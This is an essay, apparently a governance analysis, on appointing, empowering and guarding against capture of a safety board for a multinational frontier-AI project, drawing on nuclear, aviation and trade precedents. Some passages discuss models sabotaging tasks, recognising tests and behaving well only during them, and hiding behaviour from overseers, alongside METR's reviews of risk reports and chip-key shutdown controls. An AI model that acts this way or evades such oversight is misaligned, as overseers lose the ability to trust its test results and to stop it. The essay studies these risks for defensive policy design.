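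The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves the power to stop a reactor with individual countries. Each must have a licensing system and ban operating a reactor without a licence. The IAEA's policy-making body, the Board of Governors, is also political, since it consists of 35 member states. ITER's members likewise left licensing to France, although they signed their agreement under the IAEA's auspices and deposited it with the agency's Director General.

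The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is closer to an expert safety board. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Its five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. They can hold public hearings, summon witnesses and send staff to the sites, but they cannot close a building or withhold a licence.

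The board makes formal recommendations. The Secretary of Energy has 45 days to accept or reject each one and must publish the answer. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has to draw up a plan to carry it out. If the board thinks a danger is severe or imminent, it also sends the recommendation to the President. These recommendations carry more weight than ordinary advice because the Secretary can't quietly ignore them, but the Secretary, who also runs the weapons programme, still decides whether to accept them.

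A dispute in 2018 showed how much even this limited role depends on access. That May, the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for its dealings with the board. The board objected that the order would let the department withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and would exclude many less hazardous facilities from the board's oversight. It also objected that the order left out the safety of workers on the sites, and that contractors' staff could no longer talk to the board as freely. The department replied that it was clarifying responsibilities and did not intend to obstruct the board.

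The board held public hearings and told the Secretary that the order conflicted with the law, but it had no power to cancel the order. Congress settled much of the argument in December 2019 by changing the board's legal right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", and by stating that the board's work included the safety of employees and contractors. The department revised the order in 2020, and in 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on how they would work together.

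The new law came more than a year and a half after the order, and the weapons sites kept operating in the meantime. A training run could be over in a few months, so an AI safety board that lost access to the engineers could not wait for nine governments to amend the charter. Making access a condition of the licence would help. Permission would lapse if the managers refused a document or an interview and did not provide it within, say, two days, which would give them a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

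Secrecy will be the hardest part. The Secretary of Energy can still withhold classified information from people without the right clearance, and a government could similarly keep an awkward expert away from a model by denying them clearance. The nine states should therefore clear the board's members and staff when they appoint them, before any dispute begins.

### What a safety case would have to prove

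The board also needs standards to judge the project against. ASN could compare ITER's file with the approved design and with French rules on radiation. A joint AI project would have to write most of the equivalent rules itself.

A safety case for the tenfold run might begin with a claim such as "training this model in this data centre, under these controls, has less than a 1% chance of causing serious harm". To support it, the managers could argue that the model will be unable to do the harm, that the controls would stop it if it tried, or that its training has made it unlikely to try. Each argument needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a model that fails every hacking test may be harmless, but the board cannot learn from those tests whether the security team would notice a model that could hack.

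The first argument is usually the easiest to test, but a larger training run is likely to weaken it. The managers can show that the last model could not carry out a cyberattack without help, but they have to predict the next model's abilities from smaller ones because they have not trained it yet.

Even after training, a clean set of tests gives the board only limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the project gives the model 3,000 opportunities to sabotage its work and it never does. If the tests resemble real use, and p is the chance of sabotage on each task, the chance of seeing no sabotage is (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p is above about 0.1%. The board could therefore be fairly confident that the model sabotages fewer than one task in a thousand. But if staff then gave it a million tasks, up to about a thousand acts of sabotage would still be consistent with the test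 results. The results would be even less informative if the model recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, ran into similar difficulties when it reviewed a real AI company's claims about risk. It published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

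This evidence would be awkward for a board considering a tenfold run, because the run is meant to make the model more capable, which would weaken the main reason for thinking that the last model was safe. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The board would probably have to refuse the run if the managers had to prove it safe to the standard that nuclear regulators demand, but allow it if the board had to prove the danger.

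Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, but METR saw them. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Withheld evidence doesn't always change the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The public can't tell whether the missing parts matter unless an independent reviewer reads the full version and reports on them.

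METR has already developed some useful practices for this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions as well as the argument. Because that review was based on drafts, METR promised to publish an update if changes in the final public version affected its opinion. An AI safety board should do the same with each safety case, and should state whether the secret evidence makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

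But METR could do this only because companies agreed to cooperate. It can publish its doubts, but Anthropic can carry on regardless. The board of a joint AI project should have a legal right to see the full evidence without waiting for the managers' next report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability from a fixed list. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that would stop the work, so the board hears of a problem while it still has time to think.

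For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She also wants staff who disagree with their managers to be able to raise concerns through a representative, who would keep their names secret. Both ideas would give the board a source of information that managers do not control.

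ITER's proposal for a staged safety case could help when the evidence is incomplete. The board might let a training run continue up to twice the computing power used for the last model, examine the half-trained model, then decide on the next step. This works only if each stage is safe enough to learn from. Operators would probably notice a fusion reactor behaving strangely at low power, but a half-trained model might hide such behaviour from the board.

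### Who should hold the switch

The board will need to enforce some refusals by physically stopping the work. In a data centre, it could cut the power, disconnect the network or withdraw the cryptographic keys that let the chips run. Withdrawing the keys is the most precise method if permission expires automatically. For example, the chips would run for a week at a time and stop unless they received a new key. The board could then enforce a refusal by withholding the next key, without anyone entering the building.

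The technology is not ready to enforce a stop on its own. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, but they would begin by giving inspectors constant physical access to the machines, which they think reliable monitoring is likely to require. For now, a stop would depend largely on those inspectors.

If the safety board held the keys, it would not have to ask a government to carry out its decisions. But the board would be a small group with few defences of its own. The host country's police would probably guard its offices, and the host country's soldiers could seize the data centre.

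The host state is the only candidate that can stop the run by force. It could act within minutes, and its courts could punish anyone who interfered. But it could also choose to do nothing, especially if it badly wanted the model.

Sharing the keys among several members makes it harder for one government to keep a forbidden run going, but it risks giving every member a veto. Forethought's kill switches are a version of this idea and carry the same risk. Requiring many members to act together to stop a run would avoid that risk but could be too slow in an emergency.

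Suppose the board, the host's regulator and one other member state each hold a key and make mistakes independently. In a given month, each has a 5% chance of failing to renew its key for a bad reason, such as a technical fault or a trade dispute. After a valid refusal, each has a 20% chance of wrongly supplying the key anyway. The percentages are invented.

| What the chips need in order to run | Run stops for a bad reason | Run continues despite a valid refusal |
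|---|---|---|
| One holder's key | 5% | 20% |
| All three keys | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Any two of the three keys | 0.7% | 10.4% |

Requiring any two of the three keys protects better against a forbidden run than relying on one holder, and it interrupts legitimate work less often. Requiring all three gives much stronger protection, but it would interrupt legitimate work about once every seven months. Those interruptions may be justified for a run that could cause a catastrophe.

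The advantage of two keys disappears if the host can pressure the other member state, because together they can outvote the board. The third key should therefore go to a country that does not depend on the host for its defence or its chips, and there may be few such countries among the nine. The project could combine the rules by letting any one holder interrupt the run for a day and requiring two keys to restart it. This would let a holder act in an emergency without persuading anyone first, while limiting a holder acting in bad faith to a short delay, if the charter capped how often each holder could interrupt the run.

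Stopping the chips would still leave a half-trained model that someone could finish training in another data centre, so whoever holds the keys to the chips also needs control over the saved weights. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The nine governments would need a similar rule in their own countries, or at least an up-to-date register of every data centre large enough to finish the run.

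## Appointing the board and keeping its seats filled

A safety board that can cut off a data centre's chips still can't refuse a training run if it has too few members to vote, and it is unlikely to refuse many if governments appoint members who approve everything. The nine-state project's charter therefore has to settle who appoints the members, how long they serve, and who fills a seat when governments cannot agree.

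### Who nominates and who confirms

The US President nominates the five members of the NRC, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President and the Senate choose the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in the same way, but the US Code also requires them to be experts in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law does not require NRC members to have any particular qualification.

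The National Academy of Sciences, a society of leading American researchers, keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose DNFSB members, but the President can ignore it. The Academy has more influence over a board that reviews plans for disposing of nuclear waste, because the President must choose from the Academy's nominees. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* requires the Academy to nominate at least two candidates for each vacancy.

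In the European plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, the member states would appoint the experts who advise on training runs. A Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institute is keeping to its purpose, and the board's members would propose their own successors, subject to the states' approval. The trust that elects Anthropic's directors has used a similar method.

| Appointment rule | What it protects against | What it exposes the board to |
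|---|---|---|
| President nominates, Senate confirms | One person choosing the whole board | Long delays and party-line votes |
| No more than three of five members from one party | A board drawn from a single party | Capable candidates losing out because of their party |
| Legal test of expertise | Political friends who know nothing about the subject | Disputes about who counts as an expert |
| Academy nominates, President chooses | Candidates picked for loyalty | The academy's own blind spots |
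| Member states appoint | A board that no government supports | Governments picking people who will approve the runs they want |
| Members propose their successors | Governments packing the board | A closed circle of people who think alike |

The party limit and expertise test have not kept politics out of DNFSB appointments. ExchangeMonitor's *Senate votes to confirm Lee to DNFSB* (2024) reports that the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee by 54 votes to 41, mostly along party lines, a year after her nomination.

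A limit on nationality could serve a similar purpose to a party limit, which would make little sense across nine countries. If no country could have more than one citizen on a five-member board, the host could not fill it with its own citizens. However, the board would sometimes have to turn down the best candidate because of their nationality.

### What counts as expertise in AI

Nuclear engineers broadly agree on how to assess a reactor's safety, even when they disagree about the result. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the NRC expects designers to show that large core meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A candidate for a nuclear board can point to years of work with such calculations. AI researchers have no comparable target for a training run, and no accepted way to calculate whether a run would meet one.

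Experts also disagree about how worried to be. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which published machine learning researchers gave more moderate estimates of the risk than people who work on AI safety. Researchers at AI companies expected very powerful AI much sooner than academics did. A separate survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic AI risk, and that those who knew them were more worried.

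This could mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or that worried people are more likely to study them. Either way, the definition of expertise affects how often the board will refuse. If the charter asks for expertise in catastrophic risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, the board will tend to be more cautious than if it asks for a strong publication record in machine learning. I expect governments to fight over this definition as hard as over the voting rules.

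A few eminent scientists may not represent their field either. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the US President on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan.

The selectors could reduce the problem by testing what candidates can do. They could give each candidate an old safety case with several serious flaws hidden in it and see which ones the candidate finds. Experts could pass this test whether they are relaxed or worried about AI risk. The charter could also require different skills across the board, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, computer security, and judging safety cases in another industry. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting people who have tested defence technology, which would bring in members whose careers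 do not depend on AI companies.

### Conflicts of interest, pay and budget

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or used to. A joint project would make the shortage of independent candidates worse, because it would hire many of the same people.

The DNFSB's members may not work for the Department of Energy or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either. The ban does not cover past jobs, and Lee had been a manager at the department's Savannah River National Laboratory before she joined the board. This does not seem to have made her reluctant to challenge the department. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) describes a July letter in which Lee, by then the only member left, cited the department's legal duty to give the board access. One case proves little, but a ban on everyone who had ever worked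 for an AI developer would exclude a lot of useful knowledge.

Shares and future jobs are a bigger worry. A former AI researcher might own stock worth more than a whole term's salary, and a member who hopes to return to the industry has a reason not to annoy potential employers. The charter could require members to sell their shares and bar them from working for the project or any AI developer for two years after they leave. It would also have to provide pay for those two years, or few people with other options would apply.

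Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Even these groups are not entirely separate from the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

A board also needs staff who can check the managers' work. The DNFSB has about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The DNFSB expected to spend 67% of its 2025 budget on pay and benefits. The White House can affect staffing without changing the board's membership. GAO reports that in February 2025 the DNFSB withdrew its new staffing strategy to bring it into line with an executive order, and that in January 2026 it submitted its annual staffing plan to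 the government's personnel office, which approved it.

The NRC gets most of its money from licensees' fees. That would be awkward in a joint AI project, because the only licensee would be the project itself, and its managers could threaten to cut the board's budget if it refused approval too often. A fixed share of the project's budget, written into the charter, would be safer. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their institute would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, so 1% would give the board at least €100 million a year. The board would also need guaranteed computing time to run its own tests.

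### How long members should serve

If all the members' terms end together, whoever is in power that year can choose the whole board. The law that created the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) avoids this by staggering terms. The board's first five members received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, and their successors serve five years each, so one term ends every year.

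A new political majority can still take over such a board by waiting. It fills one seat a year, so it has three of the five votes by its third year. On a seven-member board with seven-year terms, it needs four seats, which takes four years.

The voting rule matters too. If a training run needs the approval of two-thirds of the board, four of five members or five of seven must vote for it. The table assumes that governments fill each seat on time with people who vote as they wish.

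| Board | Years to replace a majority | Years until the new members can block every run | Years until they can approve every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 5-year terms | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 members, 7-year terms | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 members, 10-year terms | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Governments that want to stop the project can therefore take control sooner than those that want to speed it up. That is a reasonable bias if a bad run could be catastrophic.

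Ten-year terms protect the board best, but a member's knowledge of AI could be badly out of date after four years. All of these schedules will also help less if the most dangerous training runs come in the project's first three years, because the original members will rule on most of them, and the governments that sign the charter choose all of those members at once. Drafters should worry at least as much about the first appointments as about the later ones.

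In a joint project, what counts as "a new political majority" depends on how governments vote on board members. If six of nine governments must agree on each member, an election in one country changes one vote. But if a simple majority of Forethought's weighted votes were enough, the United States could choose every new member alone, so a single American election could produce a new majority.

Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever can reappoint them. A single long term avoids this, but the project then loses good members along with bad ones. The DNFSB compromises by allowing a second term only if the Senate confirmed the member more than two years into the first. The Senate confirmed Lee about 21 months into her first term, a few months too early for her to qualify for a second, which could have kept her on the board for up to five more years.

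None of these schedules works if members can be removed early. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat on the National Transportation Safety Board, whose term ran to the end of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports that an airline executive took over the rest of the term while the courts were still considering Brown's dismissal.

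### How the DNFSB ran out of members

A board loses members as their terms expire, so it can be weakened without anyone being dismissed. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs a quorum of three members to take formal decisions, and it has not had all five since 2017.

| Period | Members | What the board could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | 2 | Limited emergency powers |
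| July 2024 to January 2025 | 3 | Full powers |
| January to October 2025 | 2 | Limited emergency powers |
| Since 18 October 2025 | 1 | Informal advice and staff reports |

Under emergency powers added by a 2022 amendment, the chair may still make formal recommendations for up to a year after the board loses its quorum, if another member agrees. This seems to have worked once, in January 2024, when the board had only two members and issued a recommendation on transporting radioactive material at Los Alamos.

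The board lost its quorum again a year later when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers became acting chair, but his term was due to end that October. The law lets members stay past the end of their terms to preserve the three-member quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum, so Summers had to leave.

Congress had created this problem while solving another. Before 2020, members could stay until a successor took office. A 2018 review found that the members got on so badly that the board had become dysfunctional, and Congress then restricted extensions to make sure they left. They left, but the President and the Senate did not replace them fast enough.

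The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose its power to make recommendations by January, when the emergency year ran out. It probably lost that power as soon as Summers left, because Lee had no colleague to agree with her. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). If nobody joins her before then, the board will have no members.

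The staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers gave them the authority to demand reports from the department, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). Department officials told GAO that the vacancies had not affected their daily dealings with the board. But without a quorum, the board cannot demand a written answer from the Secretary of Energy.

This mattered in August 2026, when the department issued 46 new or revised directives, many of them on safety. State legislators in New Mexico, where Los Alamos is, complained that the changes weakened or removed safety requirements. nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026) reports that the board still had only one member and could not make a formal recommendation about the directives. It also describes a report to Congress in which the board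 complained that the department had redacted safety information and kept the board out of regular safety meetings. Nobody can show that the department would have treated a full board differently, but a board with one member had less power to challenge it.

Within 180 days of a term ending, the law requires the President to either nominate a successor or explain the delay to a Senate committee, and to explain again every 90 days after that if the delay continues. The President can keep doing this indefinitely without penalty.

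Slow appointments alone can bring a board close to losing its quorum. If one term ends each year and each seat takes a year to fill, one seat is empty on average. If each takes two years to fill, two seats are empty, and a five-member board is down to three before anyone resigns or falls ill. Lee took her seat nearly two years after her term officially began. The DNFSB had three members for most of 2019 to 2023, about as many as we would expect with two-year delays.

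Empty seats also undo the protection of staggered terms. The DNFSB has four vacancies, so a President with the Senate's support could now choose most of its members at once instead of waiting three years.

### How one country disabled the WTO's Appellate Body

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Its seven members could serve up to two four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. The WTO appointed them by consensus, so a single country could block any appointment.

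The United States complained that the Appellate Body was going beyond the agreements governments had signed, missing its deadlines, and letting members finish cases after their terms had ended. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for the South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it disagreed with rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. The last member left in November 2020.

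Most other governments wanted to fill the seats. In early 2025, Colombia was still proposing this on behalf of 130 of the WTO's 166 members, although the proposal had already failed more than 80 times.

Because the WTO's appeals court has no members, a government that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing, since a lower panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU and a group of other members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but this does not help against a country that has not joined the agreement, such as the United States.

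The United States disabled the Appellate Body by repeatedly blocking appointments, without having to persuade anyone to abolish it or amend a treaty. If the nine-state project required unanimity for appointments, any government that disliked the safety board could do the same.

### Keeping the seats filled

The simplest remedy is to let members stay after their terms end until someone replaces them, as judges at the International Court of Justice do. This doesn't help when a member dies or resigns. It also lets governments keep a friendly member for years by failing to agree on a successor. And they can easily remove a member who has stayed on, since they can appoint someone else at any time. Limiting the extension to, say, 18 months would reduce both of these last two problems.

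If appointments don't require unanimity, no single government can empty the board by blocking every candidate. The International Court of Justice is again a precedent. Its judges need a majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the five permanent members have no veto in these elections. The UK lost its seat on the court this way in 2017. For the nine-state project, requiring six votes would still let four governments block every candidate. Requiring five would leave fewer seats empty but make it easier for a bare majority to pack the board. The lower number is safer if governments can choose only from a list of candidates that national science academies draw up.

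The strongest remedy against deliberate delay is a default appointing authority, which fills a seat if the governments have not done so within a fixed time. Under the ICSID Convention, which covers arbitration between foreign investors and states, either side can ask the president of the World Bank to appoint the missing arbitrators if the tribunal is not complete within 90 days. A joint AI project could give this job to the science academies, which would appoint the first name on their list. Governments would then gain nothing by stalling unless they preferred the academies' choice. The danger is that whoever holds the default power also becomes a target for capture.

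Whichever remedy the drafters choose, the search for a successor should start at least a year before a term ends. They could also appoint two security-cleared deputies in advance to take over as soon as a seat becomes empty.

The charter also has to specify what happens to the training run while the board is empty. An empty board halts the project under an approval rule but lets it proceed under an objection rule. With an objection rule, the governments keenest on the tenfold run could therefore get it by blocking appointments, much as a government that loses a case at the WTO gains from an empty court. With an approval rule, those governments need a working board, so they have a strong reason to appoint one. Opponents of the project could then stall appointments, so an approval rule needs a default appointing authority.

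Vacancies raise a similar problem. If approval takes two-thirds of all five seats, a board with three members left can approve nothing. If it takes two-thirds of the members still serving, two people could approve the tenfold run. It would be safer to count all five seats for approvals but let even one remaining member order a temporary pause.

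## Recognising and limiting capture

A safety board with every seat filled can still approve runs it should refuse if it has been captured. A regulator is captured when its decisions shift persistently away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it regulates or those who appoint it. This can happen without bribery. Board members who meet the project's managers every week, and its critics twice a year, may come to share the managers' view of what is reasonable without noticing.

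### Routes to capture

The best-known routes to capture are the hope of a future job and pressure on the board's budget. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) also mentions models in which companies deter regulators by threatening political or legal retaliation.

A board can also depend too heavily on the project for information. The engineers who built the model know it best, and if they choose the tests, they largely choose what the board sees. Even an honest engineer may leave a strange result out of the report because they think it is unimportant.

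Capture is harder to detect when it comes from a shared outlook. Regulators can absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they can't easily imagine another approach, which Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture. Members of an AI safety board might have trained alongside the project's managers, and both groups might take it for granted that a rival is close behind.

Some regulators have to promote an industry as well as police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A joint AI project could repeat the mistake by making its board responsible for "timely progress" as well as safety.

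The state that hosts or funds most of a joint project could also capture its safety board. The host would issue the board members' visas and security clearances, and it might supply most of the intelligence about rival projects. If it told the board that a rival was three months from a more powerful model, the board members could hardly check the claim. They might then lower their standards even if the host never instructed them to.

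The project's staff could also capture the board, even against the governments' wishes, because staff careers and reputations depend on the next run. The NRC can compare many companies, but an AI safety board would oversee only one organisation, and its inspectors might spend years in the same building as the people they inspect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on company employees for some of its certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators elsewhere do the same. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a programme created in 2005 changed this arrangement. The FAA had previously appointed these employees and dealt with them directly. Under the new programme, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives, and its managers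 and advisers filtered what reached the FAA's experts. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA was meant to keep safety-critical work for itself. It at first kept the safety documents for a new piece of flight-control software, but later handed those to Boeing too.

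The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

The FAA missed several warnings in Boeing's records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

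In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and hours later the FAA allowed Boeing to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

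On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. In both crashes a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software.

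China and Indonesia were the first countries to ground the MAX, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019).

| Date in March 2019 | Who grounded or banned the MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the UK and others, then the whole EU from 19:00 GMT |
| 13 March | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Canada, then the United States |

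Singapore and Australia barred the Boeing 737 MAX a day after American regulators had defended it, Park and Whitley (2019) report in *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore*. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada barred it after comparing the vertical movements of the two crashed planes, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019), and the United States followed later that day.

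The FAA grounded the aircraft after other countries had, but this is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. The countries that moved first probably had no better data. They grounded the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA waited for evidence of danger.

The committee's staff nevertheless concluded that Boeing had captured the FAA. Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

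Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an international panel that the FAA had commissioned also found signs of undue pressure on the representatives, and doubted that the FAA had enough engineers to oversee them.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve new company representatives, and manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

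The Act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not approve new aircraft types without a modern cockpit alerting system. Two versions of the MAX missed it. Boeing lobbied for an exemption, and Congress granted one in exchange for safety improvements to the rest of the fleet. The FAA's approval of the MAX 10 in October 2026 triggered the requirement to make those improvements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

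The reform did not fix everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. American accident investigators concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its factory workers properly, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident.

The FAA had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, which Boeing used to issue. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 it restored Boeing's authority after an eight-month review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The FAA then approved the MAX 7 in August and the MAX 10 in October, both years late. The delays suggest that Boeing can no longer get quick approval, but it is too early to tell whether the FAA can supervise Boeing well after handing back some of the work.

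### Fukushima and Japan's new regulator

Until 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the electricity company TEPCO, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima disaster. After 900 hours of hearings, NAIIC (2012) concluded that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had caused the disaster. TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. On another occasion, regulators told power companies that they need not plan for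 a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification.

NAIIC also found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO therefore opposed them through the power companies' lobby group and dragged out the talks.

The *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a follow-up by the Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. The FAA came close to this in February 2019, a month before the second crash, when a draft review of MCAS found no breach of FAA rules. An AI board could make the same mistake if it approved any model that passed a fixed list of tests.

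Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the economy ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. The commissioners hold their main meetings in public. Under a "no-return rule", the authority's staff should not go back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a future boss there. The separation was far from complete at first, because most of the NRA's staff came from the bodies it replaced.

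In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) refused to approve the restart of the Tsuruga 2 reactor. This was the NRA's first refusal under the standards it adopted after Fukushima, which forbid placing important reactor buildings above a fault that could move. The operator, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out such a fault beneath the reactor. It had applied in 2015, and the NRA had interrupted its review after finding that the company had rewritten geological data.

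Japan's largest power companies are among the operator's owners, so the refusal is good evidence that the NRA can refuse the industry. It is harder to tell whether the NRA was right, since a fault that nobody can rule out as a danger may still be harmless.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily. They want anyone who makes the claim to provide:

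- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry's motive to capture a regulator is not enough to prove capture, and neither is the fact that the industry benefits from a rule. For example, in a letter from 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that railways captured the regulator, but it contains only a prediction.

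The Boeing case meets this standard only in part. The public had an obvious interest in safe aircraft, and the FAA's increased delegation to Boeing looks like a shift in the company's favour. But Boeing hid important facts about MCAS, and deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. The FAA was also short of engineers, which would have encouraged it to delegate regardless of what Boeing wanted. The cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists because Boeing asked them to come closer to proving capture.

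An official's career can also be misleading evidence of capture. Ali Bahrami left the FAA in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. He was away for most of the 737 MAX's certification and played no part in its approval, although his career moves look suspicious. The evidence from Fukushima is stronger, because NAIIC could show what the industry wanted and how it pressed for it.

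Other scholars would accept less proof. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, argued that if an agency often adopts rules that favour the companies it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture", according to The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). Reiss (2014) objects to the label because it makes any close relationship look bad and hides the benefits, such as the information industry provides. An AI safety board would need help from the project's engineers to understand a model.

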